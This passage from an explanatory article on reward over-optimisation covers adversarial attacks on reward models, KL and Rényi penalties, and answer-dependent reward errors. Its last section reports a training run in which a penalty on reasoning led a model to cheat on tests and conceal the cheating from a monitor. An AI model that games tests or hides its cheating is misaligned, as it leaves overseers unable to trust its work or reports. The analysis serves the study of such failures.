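In a further test, Zhang and colleagues did not build in the heavy tails. They used an attack called TOMPA, which trains a model to find meaningless token patterns that a reward model scores highly. The target was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and a separate reward model provided the gold score. Under the KL penalty, extreme scores became more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and the gold score again rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the gold score levelled off. The light tails that Kwa and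 colleagues measured therefore offer limited reassurance, because training that searches for weaknesses can produce extreme scores that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, but for the same two models the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse. In addition, the gold score comes from another reward model, which may share some of the first one's mistakes.

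### Errors that depend on the answer

Over-optimisation doesn't require heavy tails. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance starts to fall when reward training takes a model too far from the original. This should not have happened if their reward models were light-tailed, like the two that Kwa and colleagues tested, and had errors that were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, although the reward models may also have been heavy-tailed.

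In practice, it is implausible that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose annotators overrate confident answers, and the model sounds more confident by making up details. Outputs with larger errors then tend to be less truthful. For example, let the true value V and the error X be jointly Gaussian with variances 1 and 4 and a correlation of −0.75. Training with β = 1 raises the proxy reward by 2 and lowers the true value by 0.5, even though the model ends up only 1 nat from the original. Halving β doubles both changes. In this case the penalty limits how far the true value falls, but any amount of training on the proxy reward lowers it.

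Selecting for higher scores can eventually stop helping if the error isn't independent of true value, even if it averages zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A score above 10 could come from an answer with a true value above 10, or from one with a true value between −1 and 1 and an error of at least 9. The second is far more likely, so almost every answer with such a score has a true value below 1. As selection gets stricter, the average true value approaches 1, because answers near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0, but its conclusion that more selection eventually stops helping still holds. If the error were independent of V and had a standard deviation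 of 2 throughout, the average true value would keep growing, at about a fifth of the score.

Clipping and Rényi penalties don't solve this problem, because they limit the effect of extreme scores without changing which answers the reward overrates. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about.

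### A penalty on what the model wrote

A training run at Google shows how a dependent error can undermine a safety measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms. But features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

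The 61% figure describes the model's vocabulary, not the number of confessions. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent cheats would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

The sum U = V + X makes the incentive easy to see. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut costs half a point:

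| Behaviour | Proxy reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 |
| Cheats silently | 1 |
| Cheats and says so | 0.5 |
| Fails honestly | 0 |

The penalty lowers the score for open cheating, but the model can avoid it by cheating without saying so in its reasoning, and keep the full reward for passing. Silent cheating therefore scores higher than open cheating, even though it is worse for the developer because a monitor that reads the reasoning is less likely to catch it. A KL penalty wouldn't correct this, because it penalizes a change in wording whether the new wording is more or less honest.

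In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The measurements also confirm the concern behind METR's question to Anthropic about training pressure on the chain of thought. In the affected run, a developer who tracked only mentions of cheating would have recorded a large improvement while cheating became more common.

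Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning more useful to a monitor, but it doesn't correct the other error, because a solution that passes by cheating earns the same reward as an honest one.
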